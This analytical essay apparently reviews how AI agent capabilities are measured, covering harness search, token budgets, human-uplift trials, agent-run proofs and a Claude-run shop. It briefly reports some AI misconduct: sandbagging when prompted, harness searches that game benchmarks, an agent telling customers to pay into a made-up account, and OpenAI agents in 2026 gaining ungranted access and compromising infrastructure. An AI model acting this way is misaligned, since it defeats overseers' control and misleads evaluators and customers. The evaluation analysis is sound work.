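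$$S(\hat H)-S(H_0)=\underbrace{S(\hat H)-S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scale}})-S(H_0)}_{\text{extra compute}}+\underbrace{S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})-S(H_0^{\text{scale}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

Across 21 experiments with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra compute for 14%. In one extreme case, the search produced a 503-line program that completed every task in a simulated household without calling the model. On a mathematics test, the method of Lin and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 48.6 points, all through overfitting. Several searches on this test found that the same answer choice was often correct.

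The averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks, because 13 of the 21 experiments used the household or the mathematics test. In the five experiments on SWE-bench Verified, the remainder was about 90% of the gain. Even that may be too high, because two of those five harnesses did worse than the original on new tasks, although the method had found no overfitting in either. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the remainder as an upper limit on the real improvement.

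Some gains do carry over to other models and new tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to improve a harness and then ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in it. Sonnet's score rose by 8 points on the tasks used to improve the harness and by 3.4 points on new ones. Most of this evidence is consistent with gains shrinking by half or more on new tasks.

The gain from a better harness may be smaller still for someone who can try many times. On LawBench, a test of predicting criminal charges, Kim and colleagues used a new harness to raise a small model's single-attempt success rate by 25 points. But with 64 attempts per task, the model solved 53 of 100 tasks in the old harness and 56 in the new one. A larger model in the old harness did 16 points worse in a single attempt than the small model in the new harness, but solved 60 tasks within 64 attempts. The new harness mostly made the small model more reliable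 at tasks it could already do, which helps an ordinary user more than an attacker who can try each task 64 times.

Agents can achieve more when their harness is adapted to one task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues let agents rewrite their memory, tools and instructions while playing the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools such as one that compares successive screens. These gains matter for safety even if they don't carry over to other games, because an attacker may care about only one target. The attacker could then use a harness that works on nothing else, as long as the target gives enough feedback to improve the harness.

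### Larger token budgets

Evaluators can also leave the harness alone and let the agent work for longer. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. In UK AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget $B$ added roughly the same number of points to the success rate:

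$$S(B) \approx a + b\log_2 B$$

UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token limit doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which is no obstacle to a serious attacker.

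Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight budget cuts them off first and shortens the measured time horizon. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' 80% horizon on cyber tasks from about two hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the past year's trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

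Outside cybersecurity, the evidence that larger token budgets raise scores is mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks, with 5 to 30 million tokens per run and automatic summaries of older steps. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs they were told whether each was correct. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath (a set of hard mathematics problems) and Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, they levelled off within the usual budget. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

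These scores are hard to apply to ordinary work because the agents got feedback on every answer, and in ordinary work nobody tells an agent which attempt was right. Such feedback is more realistic for an attacker, who usually finds out whether an attack has worked. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that general-purpose agents stopped improving in long runs, and that when they made several attempts, they often failed to pick the right one. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon barely changed when METR raised the model's token budget, so the rule that each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points may not hold for all software tasks.

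### Showing that an evaluation tried hard enough

However good these methods become, an evaluator can test only some of the possible harnesses and budgets. If $T$ is the set of setups tested and $A$ is the set of all setups that someone could build for model $m$, then

$$\max_{h \in T} S(m,h) \;\le\; \max_{h \in A} S(m,h)$$

Testing another setup can raise the best result but never lower it, so the best result is a lower bound on what is reachable. This holds for true success rates, but a measured score can exceed the true rate through luck or overfitting, so evaluators also need to confirm the best setup on fresh tasks. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which had models improve harnesses, the final test score was lower than the best score during the search in 115 of 162 runs.

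Evaluators can't prove that an agent could do no better, but they can show that they tried the obvious ways to improve its performance. In its protocol, UK AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material from leaking into development, fix glaring failures and report techniques that didn't work. Evaluators can also do as METR does and develop the harness on one set of tasks, then score the agent on another.

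Reading the failed runs shows which ones are evidence that the agent can't do the task. A run that ended because of a malformed tool call or an exhausted budget is hardly evidence of this, while one in which the agent had everything it needed and still reached the wrong conclusion is much better evidence.

Plotting success against tokens is another way to check whether an evaluation has measured the most an agent can do. If success is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluation stopped too early. If it has levelled off, more tokens won't help in that harness, though they might in a better one.

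UK AISI and Irregular also suggest looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is sensible for a buyer but can mislead a safety evaluator. Suppose a $2 run succeeds 10% of the time and a longer $10 run succeeds 30% of the time. The $2 runs cost $20 per success and the $10 runs about $33, but an attacker with only one chance would pay for the $10 run.

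All of these checks assume that the model is trying. UK AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but it had seen no evidence of them doing so unprompted.

Because some doubt always remains, Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the level of capability considered dangerous. Suppose a developer considers a 30% success rate dangerous and expects attackers to have four times the evaluation's token budget. If each doubling of the budget adds 5.4 percentage points, attackers would gain about 11 points, so the measures should start at 19%. A better harness or new tools would require a larger margin, but there is no reliable way to predict how much larger.

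Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way to comply with the EU AI Act. Appendix 3.2 of the code, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators. Examples include adapting the compute, harness, tools, prompts and fine-tuning (additional training on particular tasks). The European Commission can begin to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

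The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says that developers will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This standard rises as methods improve. UK AISI normally limited its cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens until it found that recent models could use 20 times as many.

### The best harness and the typical one

The code also asks developers to match their elicitation to both the people who might misuse a model and its expected users, which can require different tests. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running a model in several harnesses and taking the best result to find its maximum capability, but using the harness people will work with to predict its performance in deployment.

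The Terminal-Bench 4 results discussed earlier show how much a comparison between models can depend on the harness. When each model used the better of two harnesses, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 differed by only two solved tasks, so a safety evaluator should treat them as about equally capable. But a company whose staff all use the PI harness would solve twice as many tasks with GPT-6 Astra as with Claude Opus 5.

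Many attackers fall between these cases. They may have more time than an ordinary user but less money and skill than a government laboratory. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results across a range of budgets, which shows both what almost anyone could do and what a well-funded group could do.

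## Studies of human help

In most of the tests described so far, the agent works alone. In a workplace, however, somebody usually checks and corrects the work partway through, and a few corrections can make an unreliable agent look dependable.

### How a few repairs change the success rate

Suppose a job has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent of each other, the agent completes about a third of its runs:

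$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Now a person checks the work after every fifth step and repairs anything that has gone wrong. A block of five steps contains a mistake about 23% of the time, and each run has four blocks, so the average number of repairs per run is

$$4 \times (1 - 0.95^5) \approx 0.9$$

Every run now succeeds. The person makes less than one repair per 20 steps, but 64% of runs would have failed without those repairs.

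The effect grows with the length of the job. Over 100 steps, the agent alone would succeed in 0.6% of runs. With the same checks, every run would still succeed but would need about 4.5 repairs.

A less careful checker distorts the picture too. If the person notices only 80% of the spoiled blocks, the success rate for the 20-step job is

$$(0.774 + 0.8 \times 0.226)^4 \approx 0.83$$

Someone who saw the 83% and didn't know about the checks would conclude that the agent gets each step right 99.1% of the time, because $0.991^{20} \approx 0.83$. That is about one mistake in 100 steps, but the true rate is five in 100.

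In real jobs, agents often notice their own mistakes, which would raise the 36%, and people can't fix every mistake, such as when an agent has already sent a confidential email.

### Trials that take AI away

Randomized trials have mostly measured how much AI helps people, rather than how much people help AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They randomly chose whether the developers could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor Pro, on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI.

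That result describes the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer ones, in which 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these changes in the time per task when developers could use AI:

| Trial | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
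| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial lost the people and the tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

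A trial can miss the whole effect of AI if developers leave out just a few tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, or by 16%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, it will show no effect.

The time records were also unreliable. Some developers worked on another task while they waited for an agent, so it was unclear how many hours belonged to each task. Others didn't finish some of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Some said the quality of their code or the amount of documentation differed between the two conditions. If so, the recorded times were not for equivalent work.

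METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless describes the data as suggesting that newer models cause "material acceleration". The intervals alone don't support this claim, which depends on the argument about missing tasks. That argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the true speedup is. The developers' own estimates don't either, because METR's first trial found such estimates to be quite unreliable.

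### Trials that give people different AI

If people refuse to work without AI, researchers can instead compare people using different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud in which every participant had the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random, and each had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

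This design removes several of the earlier faults, because participants can't hold back tasks and don't have to give up AI. Counting only active human time also makes it clearer how to treat the hours when an agent runs while the person is away.

However, 1.8 is the speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, with no baseline for people without AI. If Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 had slowed them down, Fable 5's speedup over working without AI would be less than 1.8.

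A ratio of times can also exaggerate a small difference in results. If the Opus group made almost no progress in its last three hours, the Fable group needed only a slight lead to reach the same level more than three hours sooner. The pilot also covers only one task, on which a clock gives quick feedback, and current models are strongest at that kind of work. The pilot is better evidence that the method works than that researchers in general are now 1.8 times as fast.

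Studies can also avoid the problem by randomizing people instead of tasks. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial with researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them two months of Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group for six months. The researchers with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

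AI use differed only modestly between the groups, with 42% of the group with access using AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measured the effect of an offer that many people ignored, against a control group that often used AI anyway. Using the agent could have a much larger effect. Six months may also be too short for extra projects to turn into papers, or the agent may speed up the start of a project but not the slower parts. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had no incentive to find that the number of papers stayed flat.

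The study also shows why the random assignment was useful. Anthropic followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own, and they produced more research than those who hadn't. Without the trial, it would be hard to tell whether the agents raised their output, because people who take up new tools early may have been more productive to begin with.

### What the pair reveals about the agent

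*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a LessWrong post, argues that the speed of a person working with AI is a key part of what people care about when they discuss capabilities, and that good data on it are lacking. This speed is the right measure for a company whose staff will work with the agent, but it is much less informative about what the agent could do alone.

Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, and two agents each cut this to five. The first agent does the easy half perfectly but can't do the rest, so the person spends five hours finishing the job. The second does the whole task, usually correctly, and the person spends five hours checking it. The two agents would score the same in a trial that measures how long people take with AI, even though the second could usually complete the task alone and the first never could.

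To tell them apart, a trial needs a group in which the agent works alone, and preferably one in which people do. If $S$ is the score under each condition, the gain from working together is

$$G = S_{\text{both}} - \max(S_{\text{person}},\, S_{\text{agent}})$$

If people score 50 alone, the agent 40 and the two together 70, then $G$ is 20. If the agent instead scores 75 alone and the pair still scores 70, $G$ is −5, and the person is lowering the agent's score, perhaps by rejecting good solutions. A trial that measured only people and pairs would show a gain of 20 points in both cases.

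This is also why the pair's score isn't a reliable upper limit on the agent's own score. It would be if people always let the agent finish when it was doing well, but they can't always tell when it is.

### Navier–Stokes

A famous result has no control group, so the only way to judge how much of it was due to the agents is to find out who did what. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The proof shows that a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* refers to "10,000 autonomous AI agents under their direction", where "their" means mathematicians at OpenAI. "Autonomous" and "under their direction" apply to different parts of the work.

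The agents did the mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they found the proof about 88 hours after the first agent started. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

People decided what the agents should try to prove. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all those still open. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two requiring a proof that the fluid stays smooth and two requiring a disproof. The researchers gave these opposite goals to separate groups of agents.

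The researchers also set some easier problems. About 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to solve one, a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The researchers concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems, and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

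None of this required anyone to know the answer. The researchers covered both the proof and the disproof, using computing power in place of mathematical judgement. Moving the agents after the Euler result did take judgement, and may have been the most important thing anyone at OpenAI did that week. A program could probably have merged the groups' insights on a schedule. OpenAI ran the effort only once, so nobody can tell how much later the proof would have come without the guidance, or whether it would have come at all.

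Humans also set the budget. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at the same rate.

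Credit for the method is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems. Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from their work. According to Scientific American, he alleges that an OpenAI researcher would not say whether the model's training involved user data, which might have included the pair's private prompts. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before it was released. The company thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve a different version of the Euler problem.

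The dispute matters for measurement as well as credit. If a human idea reaches a model through its training data, the record of the run will not show it, and the idea will look like the agents' own. The rumour was also a form of help, because hearing that somebody may have solved a problem is very useful to anyone deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

The agents in Anthropic's Fermat project needed less direction during the run, mainly because mathematicians already had the proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995. The agents had to formalize it, which means rewriting it in Lean with every step spelled out. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days in August 2026, with 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code.

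Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects. A small team at Anthropic started the run. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave the mathematical direction through occasional remarks on priorities, such as that the agents should get Mazur's theorem done soon.

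Agents also did most of what the person does in the checkpoint example. They usually checked that a statement was true as written before others worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove it. No person made these repairs, so they count towards what the agents achieved alone.

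The biggest human contribution during the project may have been the team's switch to Prove2Me before the successful run. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University had designed, keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, and the agents used the map to decide what to prove next. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab where Peng works on the platform, credits it with making the proof possible.

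A lab has an interest in making this claim, but the failed attempts support it. The comparison isn't clean, because the successful run reused some work from the failed attempts, which makes up about 7% of the final proof's substantive lines. Still, the platform probably mattered more than all the instructions sent during the 11 days, and a count of those instructions would leave it out entirely.

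Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalization can now do. That seems to describe the agents' share correctly, since they carried out, with very little supervision, an enormous plan that somebody else had made.

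A single grade for autonomy would describe the Navier–Stokes and Fermat projects badly, because the agents in both would rank high on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale for writing proofs and low for choosing what to prove. In May, an AI helped solve a well-known problem posed by Paul Erdős, and 16 mathematicians later published the Leiden Declaration. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the declaration asks researchers to disclose their use of AI and properly credit earlier work. Disclosing only that AI wrote the proof wouldn't be enough, since that would be equally true of the Navier–Stokes and Fermat results. Readers would also need to know which choices people made.

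### Share of the steps and share of the decisions

In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work in a cyber espionage campaign, and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points. Security researchers questioned the estimate, partly because Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for outsiders to check it.

It is also unclear what the percentage counts. If the four to six decisions made up the remaining 10–20%, and each counted as one step, the campaign would have had only 20 to 60 steps. That is implausibly few, so the percentage must measure something else, such as effort or the number of routine operations. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show whether the campaign would have worked without the people.

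A better measure of a human decision is how much it changes the chance of success:

$$\Delta = P(\text{success with the decision}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

Suppose an agent's task takes 1,000 steps, and early on it has to choose among four approaches, only one of which works. If it chooses at random and does everything else perfectly, it succeeds 25% of the time. If a person picks the right approach for it, it succeeds 100% of the time. The person has done 0.1% of the steps but accounts for 75 of every 100 successes. Conversely, a person who clicks "approve" on 200 of the 1,000 steps and never refuses has taken part in 20% of them without changing the result.

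With a software agent, experimenters can estimate $\Delta$ directly. They save the state of the run just before the person steps in, then restart the agent from that point several times without the help. If five of 20 restarts succeed, the chance of success without the help is about 25%. Restarts are cheap if the task is a bug fix. When a run costs millions of dollars, repeating it is too expensive, so people have to judge from the transcript, where a choice that worked tends to look more obvious than it was.

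### What an intervention log should record

Such estimates need a record made at the time. For each intervention, it should contain:

- the step at which it happened, and whether the agent asked for help, a scheduled check came up or the person noticed a problem
- the exact words or changes, and whether they amounted to a correction, a hint, an approval, a manual step or a move of agents from one job to another
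- who helped, and whether they used knowledge that the agent had no way of finding
- how long the person spent
- a saved copy of the agent's state just before the help, so that others can restart the run from there.

The log should also record the time spent on checks that changed nothing, because a buyer has to pay for it. A count of interventions misses choices made outside the run, so the log should cover those too. They include who chose and worded the task, which harness and budget the agent had, how many earlier attempts failed, and who picked the final result from several candidates. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used. The prompts would show what the researchers told the agents, but not necessarily why the researchers moved them from one problem to another.

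Even a short log allows a rough estimate of what the agent would have done alone. In the checkpoint example, 36% of runs need no repair, which is exactly the agent's unaided success rate. In real work, the share of runs that succeed without an intervention is more likely to be a minimum, because people sometimes correct things that the agent would have put right itself. An evaluator with only a few runs can pool the repairs instead. With $r$ repairs per run over $k$ checks, the estimate is

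$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{k}\right)^k = \left(1 - \frac{0.9}{4}\right)^4 \approx 0.36$$

This assumes that every stretch of the job is equally hard. If most of the repairs fall in the last stretch, the evaluator should estimate each stretch separately and multiply the results.

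## Records of agents in real use

In trials and simulated workplaces, researchers choose the tasks. Companies also keep records of the jobs people give agents in ordinary work, where the results matter. These records come closest to showing operational effectiveness, but they were not designed as experiments. People decide which jobs to hand over, and the model, harness and permissions change while the records accumulate.

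### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how well coding agents do the work its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, calls their performance uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents completed a task without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
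|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The other 75% of these coding tasks include ones that agents finished with some help, so Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, is too harsh in counting them all as failures.

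The researchers chose the tasks, and an AI system judged the results. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, an "agentic classifier" looked for evidence of whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures may not match exactly.

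Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can change a success rate considerably. If a fifth of all tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, their success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

The researchers' choice of tasks is a bigger problem. If they learn what agents do badly and stop delegating it, the success rate rises although the agents are no better. If they get more ambitious, the rate can stay flat while the agents improve. OpenAI itself cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign. The gap between the easiest and hardest kinds of work gives some idea of how large this effect would have to be. That gap is 54 points, so a changed mix of these two kinds could explain the whole 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks only if about 43% of all tasks had moved from serving code to monitoring:

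$$\frac{46-23}{79-25} \approx 0.43$$

A shift that large seems unlikely, although the September report found notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring runs. Researchers could also have become more selective within each kind of work, which this calculation does not account for.

Even a real improvement can't be credited to the model alone. In October, the median researcher's use of agents came to $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. OpenAI says possible reasons for the increase include more activity, more expensive models, and changes in model behaviour and harnesses. The October agents therefore probably differed from the March ones in all the ways that the earlier experiments tried to separate.

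The two rows of the table are just enough for a rough conversion into METR's time horizons. On a logarithmic scale, the middles of the two bands are 2.83 and 5.66 hours. The log-odds of success in October were −0.16 and −0.62 at those lengths, so they fell by 0.46 for one doubling, and the 50% horizon was

$$2.83 \times 2^{-0.16/0.46} \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}$$

The same calculation gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for March, which implies a doubling time of five months. It also gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for October. This matches Ramez Naam's estimate for real tasks at OpenAI, probably because he started from the same figures. METR's newest tasks suggest a 50% horizon of about a working week for recent models, some 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated for October.

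Part of that difference is due to what counts as success. Nobody could step in during METR's runs, but a researcher at OpenAI can correct an agent to save ten minutes, which turns a possible unaided success into an aided one. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, so a count of unaided successes leaves out most of them.

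### How long agents run before a person steps in

Outside AI companies, builders of agents have mostly limited how much the agents do without human intervention. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed practitioners and found that 68% of the agents in use ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. The survey is a year old, which is a long time in this field, and its respondents chose to answer. Its finding raises the question of whether the agents stopped because they couldn't do more or because their builders didn't allow them to.

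Much more detailed data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Claude models that other companies had built into their own products. In Claude Code, the study measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Only the most extreme turns grew much longer. The longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat.

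A median turn length of 45 seconds is weak evidence of a model's ability, because most requests are small. Any competent model finishes quickly when a user asks it to rename a variable.

Anthropic argues that the longest turns are evidence of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason it gives is that the length of these turns increased smoothly. If better models had caused the increase, the length should have jumped with each release. This pattern is suggestive, but people take time to adopt a new model and learn what it can do, which would smooth out a jump. The number of users was also growing quickly, and newcomers use the product differently.

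Anthropic also contrasts the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The two figures may reflect the same performance, because METR's is the time a person would need for the task. An agent that works seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes.

Better evidence comes from the reasons why turns stopped. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 completed turns and another of 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common reasons:

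| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostics or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
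| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Limited permission clearly explains the 12% of stops where Claude lacked credentials or access, and perhaps many of the requests for approval. Offering a choice of approaches looks more like caution, since Claude could have picked one. Whether it should have depends on how much the user cared which one it used. Limited ability is more likely to explain some of the interruptions, but the category "technical context or corrections" includes both mistakes by the agent and facts that nobody had told it.

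Users' habits also affect how much an agent does without approval. Claude Code asks users to approve every action unless they change the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems instead. Both groups could use the same models, so the difference in how often they let it run without approvals mostly comes from the users and their work.

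Agents in other companies' products show a similar pattern. A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the calls, and it tended to label them as involving a person when none was involved. The pattern suggests that agents' limited ability isn't the main reason people supervise them. If it were, people would supervise the hardest tasks most closely. They may supervise complex tasks less because approving every step of a long task is too tedious.

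For Claude Code, small requests, permissions and caution probably explain more of the short runs than limited ability does. That doesn't show the agents would have succeeded if left alone. Evaluators could test this by restarting a sample of runs from where they stopped, supplying the missing access in some and telling the agent to continue on its best guess in others. If a run still failed, that would suggest that the model or missing information was the cause.

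In Anthropic's internal data, Claude Code's success rate on staff's most difficult tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Succeeding more often with less help is a good sign that the agent improved. But Claude judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded, and staff received new models and product features during those months.

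### A shop run by Claude

In a field trial, researchers can follow one agent closely for weeks. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent could search the web, write notes, message customers and suppliers, and set prices. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves.

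The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while told them to pay into an account it had made up. Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on a lack of suitable prompts and business tools.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went much better, and weeks with a loss became rare. By then Claude Sonnet 4 was running the shop, and Sonnet 4.5 later replaced it. The agent had also gained a customer database, a better inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for checking prices. Another agent acted as chief executive, and new procedures required the shopkeeping agent to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer.

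The model and its tools changed together, so each is a confound for the other. Let $M_1$ and $H_1$ be the first model and its setup, and $M_2$ and $H_2$ the later ones. The improvement in profit $S$ is then

$$S(M_2,H_2)-S(M_1,H_1)=\underbrace{S(M_2,H_1)-S(M_1,H_1)}_{\text{new model, old setup}}+\underbrace{S(M_2,H_2)-S(M_2,H_1)}_{\text{new setup, new model}}$$

Calculating either term on the right requires $S(M_2,H_1)$, the new model's profit in the old shop, which no published phase measured. An inventory system that displays costs would have done little for a model that always checks them, but might have helped a careless one a great deal.

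Anthropic considered the procedures one of the most effective changes. That is plausible, because an agent that must look up a price before quoting it is less likely to sell at a loss. But this is a judgement by people who watched the shop, and they did not compare the same week with and without the procedures.

Profit depends on who is shopping as well as on the model and its tools. *The Wall Street Journal* put a version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025, where reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock and the shop lost hundreds of dollars. Anthropic's staff had also enjoyed testing the agent's limits. Ordinary office workers would probably have been easier customers than either group.

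Trials that give an agent one long task in the outside world are sometimes called open-world evaluations. Their main strength is that researchers can log every human action and read the whole record afterwards. For a shop, the log should include each delivery and repair by Andon Labs. These trials usually produce only one result per setup, which is their main weakness. Researchers could get more results from a shop by switching between the old and new tools every week, with the same model and customers, though customers who had learned how to get a discount would still know how the next week.

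### Access that agents obtain for themselves

The shop's owners decided which tools the agent could use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access they had not been given, and OpenAI says the agents compromised its research infrastructure.

The experimenter therefore doesn't always control which tools an agent has. Most of the experiments described earlier treat tool access as a setting, like the token budget, that the experimenter can hold equal for two models. If one model stays within its permissions and the other exceeds them, they have different tools despite identical settings. The second model's score then includes whatever the extra access contributed. Some of that contribution should be credited to the model, because finding a way to get more access is an ability, but a buyer who enforces the permissions wouldn't get the same result.

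An evaluator who lists only the tools an agent was granted will also underestimate what the agent can do. Records should list both the access an agent was granted and the access it used. If the two differ, the run should not count as an ordinary success.

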